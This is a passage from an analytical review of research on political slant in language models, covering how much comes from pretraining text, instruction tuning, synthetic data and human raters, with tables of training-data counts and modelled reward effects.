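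Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, kept the questionnaire but let the models answer in their own words. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and established surveys of values, and presented each in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite view. They ran every version three times with each of ten lead-ins on 11 models, which gave 88,110 responses. The scores varied a good deal with the wording, but the tuned models were generally further left than the base models.

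The reversed statements prevent the common mistake of labeling a model left-wing because it agrees with everything on a quiz full of left-wing statements. Here, agreeing with both a statement and its opposite cancels out, so such a model scores zero. But a neutral model also scores zero, so the score can't distinguish a confused base model from a neutral one.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, made the task easier by giving the model examples. They used a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire that 192 members of the national parliament had filled in. For each politician, they gave the model the answers to 60 questions and had it predict the answer to another. They then compared the predicted share of "yes" answers across all the politicians with the real share. A model is unbiased on this measure if the two shares match.

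They concluded that tuning usually had a small effect but sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. Their example is the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points before tuning and underestimated it by 26.5 points afterwards. The overestimate is little sign that the model leaned conservative before tuning. Only about 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the base model must have predicted about 51%, which is close to a coin flip. Tuning gave the model a strong lean towards predicting disagreement. It then predicted only about 3% agreement, so it was wrong about most of the politicians who agreed.

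The results are more informative on questions where the base model could clearly do the task. It correctly predicted individual politicians' answers 82% of the time on redistribution and 77% on the environment, compared with about 50% by chance. Its bias on these questions was 3.4 and 4.5 points, with standard errors of 3.8, so it may have had none. After tuning, its bias was 4.9 and 10.8 points. This suggests that a base model can be close to neutral when it can do the task, but the 60 examples also indicated whose opinions to imitate, and could easily outweigh any lean the model would show without them.

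A test of bias between countries gives the clearest case of a preference that appears only after tuning. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven pairs of base and tuned models on international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. It asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China even though much of its training text was Chinese. The tuned version favoured China by 2.91 in log odds, or about 18 to 1.

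Bladon and Bent also checked whether the base models were answering at all. All but one put at least 99% of their probability on the two permitted answers, A and B. This rules out the rambling that spoiled Rozado's quizzes, but not guessing, because a model that always picked A would score as neutral when its results were averaged over both answer orders. To guard against this, they used only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most of the models' preferences reversed when the question was reversed. They acknowledge that a base model could still have a preference that the test doesn't bring out.

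Their results are about countries, and tuning might affect party politics differently. They also found that one supposed base model, GLM 4, behaved more like a tuned one, perhaps because its developer had mixed instructions and answers into its training text. If this practice is common, some comparisons of base and tuned models actually compare lightly tuned models with heavily tuned ones.

### Can a model report what tuning did to it?

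*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) asked seven assistants to fill in a dozen political scales, then estimate how they would have answered without fine-tuning. On average, they placed themselves 13% to the left of a typical American, but estimated that they would have been only 3% to the left without fine-tuning. ChatGPT's two answers differed the most, at 34% more liberal with fine-tuning and 6% more conservative without it. Meta's assistant was the exception, estimating that fine-tuning had made it slightly less liberal.

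These estimates are not evidence about training. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the models have no internal record they could use to separate the effects of the two stages. A model asked how fine-tuning changed its politics can only give a plausible answer, and its training text includes articles claiming that fine-tuning makes models liberal.

The study tested only one model both before and after tuning, Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version scored 11% more liberal on average across the 12 scales. Neuman and colleagues note that this equals the average effect the assistants had estimated, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since it compares one pair of small models with seven guesses about other models.

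The 11% average also depends heavily on two scales. The tuned model scored 95% more liberal than the base model on a five-item measure of sexism, and 43% more liberal on right-wing authoritarianism. The average falls to 3% without the sexism scale, and without either scale the tuned model is about 1% more conservative than the base model. The base model had chosen "strongly agree" for every item on the sexism scale, which may reflect a habit of agreeing more than any attitude to women. The same model got the most liberal score possible on Pew's ideology scale. Since one ideology is unlikely to produce both results, it seems more likely that the base model was responding to the format of the questions.

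### Inside Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied the same pair of models but looked at their internal activity as well as their answers. Each layer of a language model processes text by producing a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers use to predict the next word. If a model distinguishes Republican from Democratic language, the distinction should show up in these numbers.

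To find it, Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and took the hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers, from layer 18 of 32. Tam then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of those numbers that best separated the two parties' tweets. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Multiplying each number in a hidden state by its weight and adding the results gives a partisan score, which is positive for Republican-sounding text and negative for Democratic-sounding text. In a pair with one tweet from each party, the Republican tweet scores higher about 93.5% of the time.

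Tam then gave both models 84 prompts. Most were unfinished sentences on contested issues, history or science, and some had no obvious politics, such as "The best way to cook a steak is...". The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The tuned model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. One extreme score, on a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation, accounts for much of the base model's range, but the standard deviation, which depends less on extremes, was also more than two thirds lower in the tuned model.

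The models' text changed in a similar way. The base model continued the Heritage Foundation prompt in the foundation's voice and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", but predicted that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The tuned model described each organisation from the outside and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

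These examples make it doubtful that a base model has a political position in the way an assistant can, since the same model can write as an activist for either side. It could still lean left by writing left-wing documents more often or more fluently. Tam's experiment doesn't measure this, because it shows how widely the scores spread, not how often the base model took each side. A base model that wrote as a progressive two thirds of the time would also have a wide spread.

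#### Five features that fall silent

To see what lay behind the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into features from a dictionary, in this case up to 64 at once out of 32,768. Tam read the tweets that most strongly activated the leading partisan features and found five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden, progressive advocacy for legislation, and Republican messages about crime and inflation.

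These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero in the tuned model on all 84 prompts. Tam then added features artificially while the models were writing. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature turned up and "a moral imperative" with the progressive feature. The tuned model's partisan score moved exactly as much as the base model's, but its text hardly changed, and it described the programmes neutrally both times.

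Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in the model but disconnects it from what the model writes. In earlier work, Tam reversed the tuned model's stances by pushing it along the whole partisan direction instead of along a single feature. So the model can still produce partisan text, and Tam suggests that a long conversation with an obviously partisan user might lead it to do so.

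#### How much one small model can show

The most serious limitation is that Tam learned the partisan direction only from the tuned model. Tuning rearranges a model's internal features, so the same direction may mean something else in the base model. Tam says that the base model's scores should not be read as Republican or Democratic, although they seem to correlate with the text. Checking what they mean would require learning a direction from the base model itself. Without that, we can safely conclude that the range shrank, but the evidence that partisanship shrank comes mostly from reading the outputs.

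Part of the shrinkage may also have little to do with politics. The tuned model answers nearly everything in the same formal, organised style, and the feature that contributed most to its partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts seems to represent that style. Across all the prompts, the tuned model used 244 different features, compared with 706 for the base model. A model that writes about everything in one style will have more uniform hidden states on any topic. The political labels are also uncertain, since a feature that Tam associates with social justice also activated on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

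Finally, this is a single small model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Meta tuned it with example answers and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Tam thinks other methods might give different results, and that Grok, with its deliberate editorial voice, probably would.

#### Balance in prose, slant in questionnaires

Tam's tuned model wrote balanced answers to every political prompt, but Neuman and colleagues found that the same model had moved left on most of their scales. Tam attributes the difference to the forced-choice format, in which the model has to pick a side and may happen to pick the one the questionnaire counts as progressive.

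This probably explains much of the conflict for Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't explain the slant in assistants generally. Readers in Westwood and colleagues' survey also perceived a slant in ordinary prose, and in Stray and colleagues' survey, a Llama model's default answers won more approval from liberals. Tam's evidence for balance comes from reading the outputs, without ratings from people of either party, so Tam could have missed a milder lean in the framing or choice of arguments.

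### Tuning on film reviews also moves the score

Even if a base model could answer every question and moved three points to the left after tuning, it would be unclear whether political content in the tuning had caused the shift. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one at a time. Four datasets were political and included news articles and conversations between voters and chatbots. The other four, which were meant to be neutral, contained film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test with ten different instructions and several technical settings, producing 2,693 completed tests.

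The neutral data changed the scores about as often as the political data did. Counting both axes, the neutral datasets produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task, and the political datasets in 24 of 32. Some of the shifts were large. Mathematics problems moved Llama's economic score by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, which is more than the distance between the centre and the average chat model in Rozado's 2024 study. There were exceptions, such as Gemma, whose economic score shifted by 1.5 points after training on political news and hardly at all after training on film reviews.

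These models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment shows what further tuning does to an assistant. Turning a base model into an assistant could have a larger or smaller effect. Kamal and colleagues take their results as a reason to doubt the test, since reading mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics. Fine-tuning on almost anything may also change how a model handles the test's format, such as how readily it picks "strongly agree", and the test would count that as a political shift.

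Without a control, a shift in slant after tuning is weak evidence that the assistant data caused it. A fair comparison would tune two copies of the same base model, one on the usual assistant data and one on data with no political or moral content, and attribute only the difference between them to the assistant data. None of the comparisons of base and tuned models described here did this.

In Kamal and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's economic score mostly moved the opposite way from Mistral's. But when companies turn base models into assistants, the measured shift is usually to the left, across several model families and in written text as well as in quizzes. Random disturbance cannot easily explain such a consistent direction, so tuning for assistants probably adds to the slant, or else it reliably brings out a lean that the models share because they learned from similar text. Rozado's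 writing tests suggest that at least a mild lean exists before tuning. To find out more, researchers need to compare a model's answers with its training text, which few developers disclose. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) makes this comparison for the open OLMo 3 models at each stage of training.

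## How much of the slant comes from the text models learn from?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training datasets they examined. The 2026 version of the study covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose developers publish their training text. The models learned from different pretraining datasets, so one shared collection can't explain the imbalance in all of them.

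Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from the datasets, except for the preference data, which they processed in full. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. The neutral label includes everything non-political.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
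|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In the Dolma 3 pretraining data, 64% of the partisan text leans left. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contain less political text, but 86% of their partisan text leans left. A model that reproduced either proportion would write mostly left-leaning partisan text.

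### How reliable are the counts?

Language models did the labelling, so their own political slant may have affected the results. A left-leaning labeller might well treat moderately left-wing text as normal and label it neutral, which would hide part of the imbalance. This fits the validation results. On 2,923 news articles rated by human annotators, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, they identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The true ratios may therefore be higher than those in the table.

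False alarms are harder to rule out. The models gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, because the models labelled about 94% of Dolma 3 neutral. But with so many neutral documents, even a 2% error rate would make nearly a third of the partisan labels wrong. The validation set can't be used to measure the error rate on neutral web pages, because it didn't include any.

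Ceron and colleagues also checked where the documents came from. Among partisan documents from 94 of the most-visited American news sites, the share from left-leaning sites was 80% in Dolmino 3, 85% in Dolma 3 and 86% in RefinedWeb. However, 74 of the 94 sites (79%) count as left-leaning, so a crawler that took the same number of documents from each site would produce nearly the same imbalance. Much of the skew probably reflects what is online. Heavier filtering by developers doesn't seem to have caused it, since RefinedWeb and the Pile, the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, are also the most skewed.

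The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so assistants can't have written its left-leaning documents. Its ratio of 2.55 is therefore good evidence that text written by people was already skewed left.

### Where the tuning data are most one-sided

The study also reports document counts for OLMo 2, the previous generation, on eight policy issues. In the table below, the first number for each issue is the count of documents on the left-wing side.

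| Issue | Main pretraining text | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and minority protections | 4,219 to 1,137 (3.7 to 1) | 1,466 to 43 (34 to 1) |
| Environmental protection | 1,513 to 376 (4.0 to 1) | 304 to 9 (34 to 1) |
| Social welfare | 1,427 to 438 (3.3 to 1) | 181 to 15 (12 to 1) |
| International cooperation | 859 to 534 (1.6 to 1) | 72 to 12 (6.0 to 1) |
| Limits on migration | 588 to 413 (1.4 to 1) | 87 to 17 (5.1 to 1) |
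| Law and order | 1,774 to 1,310 (1.4 to 1) | 115 to 51 (2.3 to 1) |
| Free markets | 2,134 to 681 (3.1 to 1) | 108 to 44 (2.5 to 1) |
| Budget cuts | 1,289 to 363 (3.6 to 1) | 56 to 17 (3.3 to 1) |

The SFT data are about nine times as one-sided as the pretraining text on minority rights, but no more one-sided on free markets or budgets. The pattern is similar for OLMo 3, whose SFT data have a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on the first five issues in the table but not on the last three.

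The extra skew is concentrated on issues where an assistant trained to avoid harm would have something to say about vulnerable groups, or where an honest one would affirm climate science. This is roughly what the prosocial account predicts. If the people who produced the example answers had simply favoured their own party, the economic issues should have tilted too. Welfare and foreign policy fit less well, and the SFT counts for some issues are small.

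Some of these left-leaning documents may just be polite replies from an assistant. One of the most frequent topics in OLMo 3's partisan SFT documents has the keywords "stereotypes", "inclusive", "discrimination", "harmful" and "respect", which read like an assistant declining to write a racist joke. Three safety collections supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts, or 5%. Only 2.6% of the sampled documents received any partisan label, so the safety examples could make up a large part of the left-leaning total. Sorting the left-leaning documents by source collection would show whether they do.

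### Do models repeat the stances in their text?

To compare text with models, Ceron and colleagues scored each dataset on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their sum. Scores range from −1 (unanimous opposition) to 1 (unanimous support). RefinedWeb has 839 documents for environmental protection and 217 against, so it scores 622/1,056, or 0.59.

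The researchers scored the models with 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. Each statement had six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, and they ran each wording 30 times with each of 12 instructions, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
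|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but the intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight points. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and model is already in place during pretraining. They call it an association, not proof of cause, and cite a similar result by Xu and colleagues (2025) on US Supreme Court cases.

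A bigger problem is that the study scores support for each issue, and support is the left-wing position on four issues but the right-wing position on the other four. Any two sources that lean left will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, which alone produces a high correlation. Using the study's document counts, the scores of a model that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal strength would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91. The correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, is 0.88.

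So the correlations show that text and models lean the same way, but they give very little evidence about whether a model's views on particular issues follow its text. One hint that they do is that law and order has the weakest stance in most of the datasets and also in most of the models. A stricter test would recode all eight issues so that a positive score always meant left. The imaginary model would then have eight identical scores and show no correlation with anything.

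The design also can't link a model's slant to its own dataset in particular, because the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Swapping Falcon 2's text for Pythia's would hardly change the result.

The correlations also don't measure how much of the slant comes from tuning. Halving all of a model's scores leaves its correlation unchanged, so slant could have increased a lot after SFT even though the correlation rose only from about 0.91 to 0.96. The models' stances were weak before tuning. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 each had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four, largely because it often failed to give a valid answer.

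Still, OLMo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions, and random guessing would have averaged out over so many answers. Like Rozado's writing tests, this suggests a mild lean before tuning. It is less clear whether that lean came from human writing, because the base model was also trained on a good deal of text written by AI assistants.

### When assistants write the training text

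*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the sources of the OLMo 3 training data. The second of three pretraining stages, before official tuning begins, mixes ordinary web pages with instructions and answers from Tülu 3, an earlier tuning collection. The Tülu 3 material makes up about 1% of that stage. Counting the mathematics, code, quizzes and worked reasoning, more than half of the stage's text is listed as synthetic. Bladon and Bent suspected something similar of GLM 4. A "base model" of this kind has already been trained on some examples of how an assistant responds.

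Machine-written answers are even more common in the tuning data. The largest source of everyday conversation in the SFT data is WildChat, with 302,406 prompts. The developers replaced its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Other OpenAI models wrote most of the tool-use examples.

The chat version of OLMo 3 also starts from a sister model that was trained to reason step by step. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote both the reasoning and the answers in that model's chat and safety examples. The developers knew these examples could pass on political views, since they filtered out reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". They list no equivalent filter for American party politics.

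People did not choose the preferred answers in most of the preference data either. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. In others, a GPT model judged the answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar approach for OLMo 2, with partly synthetic examples and synthetic preferences.

The preference data's ratio of 4.46 should be interpreted carefully because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. If both lean left equally, the pair doesn't push the model further left. In the value-drift experiments, chosen and rejected answers in two common datasets hardly differed in stance. A more useful measure would compare the political stances of the two answers within each pair.

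The study also leaves out OLMo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning, on the grounds that its data are mainly mathematics and code. By the developers' figures, 29% of the chat model's prompts in this stage are general conversation, and a Qwen model scores the answers to open-ended questions. This stage may have little effect on politics, but it is another point where one model influences another.

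In a test described in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers extracted about 930,000 examples from a tuned model and used them in place of the original SFT data to train OLMo 2 7B. The resulting model performed comparably to one trained on the original data on most benchmarks, with one exception. The benchmarks did not cover politics, but a method that transfers most of an assistant's skills to another model might well transfer its slant too.

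For OLMo 3, the text and tuning explanations of the slant overlap, because the tuning data include answers written by other assistants. A left-leaning answer by GPT-4.1 could reflect the web pages that model learned from, the people who rated its answers, or OpenAI's rules about harmful content, but it counts as text once it becomes a training example. To explain the SFT data's ratio of 6.28, we would mostly need to know where those assistants got their slant, and their training data are not public.

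### Changing the text and watching the model

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by training copies of one model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining copies of each model on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They filtered out hateful posts so that any effect would come from respectable text.

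The models' political leanings generally shifted toward those of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit, which moved RoBERTa from moderately authoritarian (2.97) to moderately libertarian (−3.03) on the social axis of the Political Compass Test. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to an extreme.

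Kamal and colleagues later found that even training on film reviews can shift these scores, so the size of a shift means little by itself. The direction is more informative. Left-wing and right-wing posts have much the same format and style, so if training had shifted the scores regardless of the posts' politics, both copies of the model should have moved in the same direction.

Feng and colleagues also found effects outside the questionnaire when they trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-wing Reddit did better than its right-wing counterpart at detecting hate speech against Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and worse at detecting hate speech against white people (85.1 against 86.9). These differences are small, but they appeared in a practical task that didn't involve giving political opinions.

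A newer experiment controls the text more tightly. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) took 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok, and fine-tuned copies of the same model on one version or the other. The subjects and genre are the same, so the main difference is how each encyclopedia treats its subjects.

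They then measured how readily a model accepts a user's argument. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values debated each model for five turns. In part of the experiment, users with opposing values defended the same position. For instance, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. Unlike a questionnaire, this separates a model's preference for a kind of reasoning from its agreement with the conclusion.

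The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often even without fine-tuning. Versions fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles favoured left-leaning users by 13.1 percentage points, while those fine-tuned on Grokipedia articles slightly favoured right-leaning users, by 1.2 points. That is a large effect, given that none of the articles included instructions on how to treat users.

The experiment shows that text can change a model's slant, but not that Wikipedia or the rest of the web originally caused it. The model trained on the articles at the end of training, when text has more influence, and on nothing else at that stage. In ordinary pretraining, an encyclopedia is a small part of the mixture. Grokipedia was also written by an assistant, Grok, so the experiment partly measures how well Grok's slant passes to another model.

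Tuning can also weaken the link between what a model has learned and what it writes. Tam found that a tuned Llama model stayed balanced under pressure that made the base model partisan. To find out how much pretraining text contributes to the slant, researchers would have to pretrain two models from scratch on text with different political balances, then tune both in the same way. None of these experiments did that, presumably because of the cost.

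### What a reward model inherits

Pretraining text can also affect preference training, because developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. To train it on raters' comparisons, the usual method takes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

and adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%.

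A reward model can reflect values that none of its raters expressed, because their comparisons directly constrain its scores only for the answers they saw. Someone who chose between two recipes, or two explanations of a computer bug, expressed no view on whether freedom matters more than love. The reward model still has to score answers about freedom, and it does so using associations that the underlying language model learned from its training text.

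Christian and colleagues tested this with two groups of words from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love". They had ten leading reward models score answers to 27 versions of a question about the greatest thing ever. The models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma did. On average, five of the Gemma group's ten top-scoring answers were communion words and none were agency words.

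Different preference data could have caused this, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The difference between the models was largest at the start of training and then shrank. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped shrinking roughly a third of the way through and never disappeared. Larger sets of comparisons reduced it further, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

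The same preferences appear in the Llama and Gemma base models before any tuning, which suggests they come from pretraining. This doesn't show which text is responsible, because Meta and Google don't publish their pretraining data. The tests also used one-word answers, which are very different from a paragraph about immigration.

Agency and communion don't correspond to right and left. Conservatives may talk more about economic freedom, but liberals defend reproductive freedom, and family and community are as much conservative themes as liberal ones. Christian and colleagues' results on moral foundations don't match the parties either. On the positive questions, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma group favored words about care, loyalty and purity. Both sets mix values liberals stress with values conservatives stress.

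If a partisan lean passes into reward models in the same way, comparing a model before and after preference training will understate the role of the text. In the earlier example of a model that went from 60/40 to 80/20, the reward contributed 1.0 of the final 1.4 in log odds, so the raters seemed responsible for most of the lean. But if two fifths of that 1.0 came from the language model underneath the reward model, that adds 0.4 to the 0.4 already in the starting model. The models would then have learned 0.8 of the 1.4, or 57% of the lean instead of 29%, before any rater compared two answers.

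## Do the people who write and rate training answers put the slant there?

A reward model depends on the people whose comparisons it learns from, just as SFT depends on the people who write the example answers. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article about the study by Santurkar and colleagues, suggests that models can reflect the opinions of annotators and even of the companies that hire them.

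There is little evidence that raters' own politics caused much of the slant. Example answers change a model's stances, often by a lot, but language models now write many of those answers and do much of the rating.

### Who were the raters?

The best-documented raters worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write example answers and rank the model's outputs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Among the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, there were about as many men as women, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The paper's summary of the survey doesn't mention politics, and American party labels might not have fitted most of the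 respondents anyway.

OpenAI chose the people who wrote and rated its training answers partly because their judgments matched those of its researchers. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, including political text, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. It also checked whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

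OpenAI surveyed 21 of its labellers for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and found that they were more likely to be white and American. Anthropic's raters were probably mostly American too. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic relied on about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from the American workforce of Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The MTurk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week.

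Researchers have since collected feedback from a much wider range of people. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. It is useful for studying how people differ, but it doesn't show who rated any commercial assistant's answers.

Companies now disclose less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found few details about how the companies selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Attributing today's slant to liberal raters therefore requires guessing who the raters are.

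### Do liberals and conservatives rate differently?

The people who write and rate training answers do add slant on some questions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37). Squaring the correlation shows that politics accounts for about 14% of the variation between raters. Raters' agreement with racist beliefs was a better predictor (−0.51).

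Conservative raters did, however, give higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English and to posts with swear words. A more conservative pool of raters might therefore produce an assistant that swears less but also objects less to racism, which is not simply a shift to the right.

Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary data collection, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Beliefs about racism and about the harm of hate speech still predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning is not among the significant associations they report.

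Sap and colleagues recruited raters on MTurk and screened for political diversity, but 59% of their raters were liberal and 29% were conservative. If Anthropic's MTurk workers were similar, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about two to one.

Political differences between raters can carry over into models trained on their labels. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate classifiers on Republicans', Democrats' and independents' labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news. On new comments, the classifiers' labels differed less than the raters' had, but political differences remained. This finding may not apply to assistants, which write text rather than just sort it.

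Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more closely in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, such as a question about why women are annoying. Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on toxicity. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on liberals' ratings and, separately, on an equal number of conservatives' ratings.

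The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about 5 percentage points) higher on emotional awareness, but their toxicity scores did not differ. How the researchers combined ratings sometimes mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote.

The political effect may be small partly because people on the same side often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Ali and colleagues also didn't measure the models' political stances, which can change independently of tone. A model could, for example, become slightly more sympathetic in tone without changing its position on abortion.

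### How much could a skewed pool matter?

Suppose 60% of raters lean left and 40% lean right, and each prefers their own side's answer 70% of the time. The left-leaning answer then wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of comparisons. A reward model that learns this exactly will score the left answer ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16 higher. If the starting model gives left and right answers equally often, the tuning formula multiplies the odds of a left answer by exp(β × 0.16). The tuned model then gives the left answer 58% of the time if β is 2, and 96% of the time if β is 20.

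| Raters on the left | How often raters prefer their own side's answer | Left answer wins | Reward gap | Left answers at β = 2 | At β = 10 | At β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 70% | 54% | 0.16 | 58% | 83% | 96% |
| 67% | 70% | 57% | 0.27 | 63% | 94% | Over 99% |

The last row uses the two-to-one ratio from Sap and colleagues' sample. A small skew among raters can matter a great deal, but only when training optimises strongly for the reward. Majority voting also enlarges the skew. If five raters judged each pair and the majority decided, the 54% would become 57%. OpenAI mostly used one rater per comparison, which avoids this.

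Strong optimisation is common, at least on paper. Following common practice, Bhatia and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at 0.05 for standard RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, which correspond to β values of 20 and 10 in the formula used here. But a training run can stop long before it reaches the formula's solution, and the reward model has to learn the gap first. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for an opinion of any kind, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. With so few relevant comparisons, the reward model may never have learned a political preference that weak.

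### What example answers and ratings do to stances

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, measures these effects in four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, as they go through SFT and then preference training. The researchers took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular intervals during training, they had each model answer every question five times, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

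Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed stances quickly. When Llama 3B was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration neared its peak after 9% of the training steps. The models' final stances resembled those in their training data. Of the relevant WildChat conversations, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers supported the topic.

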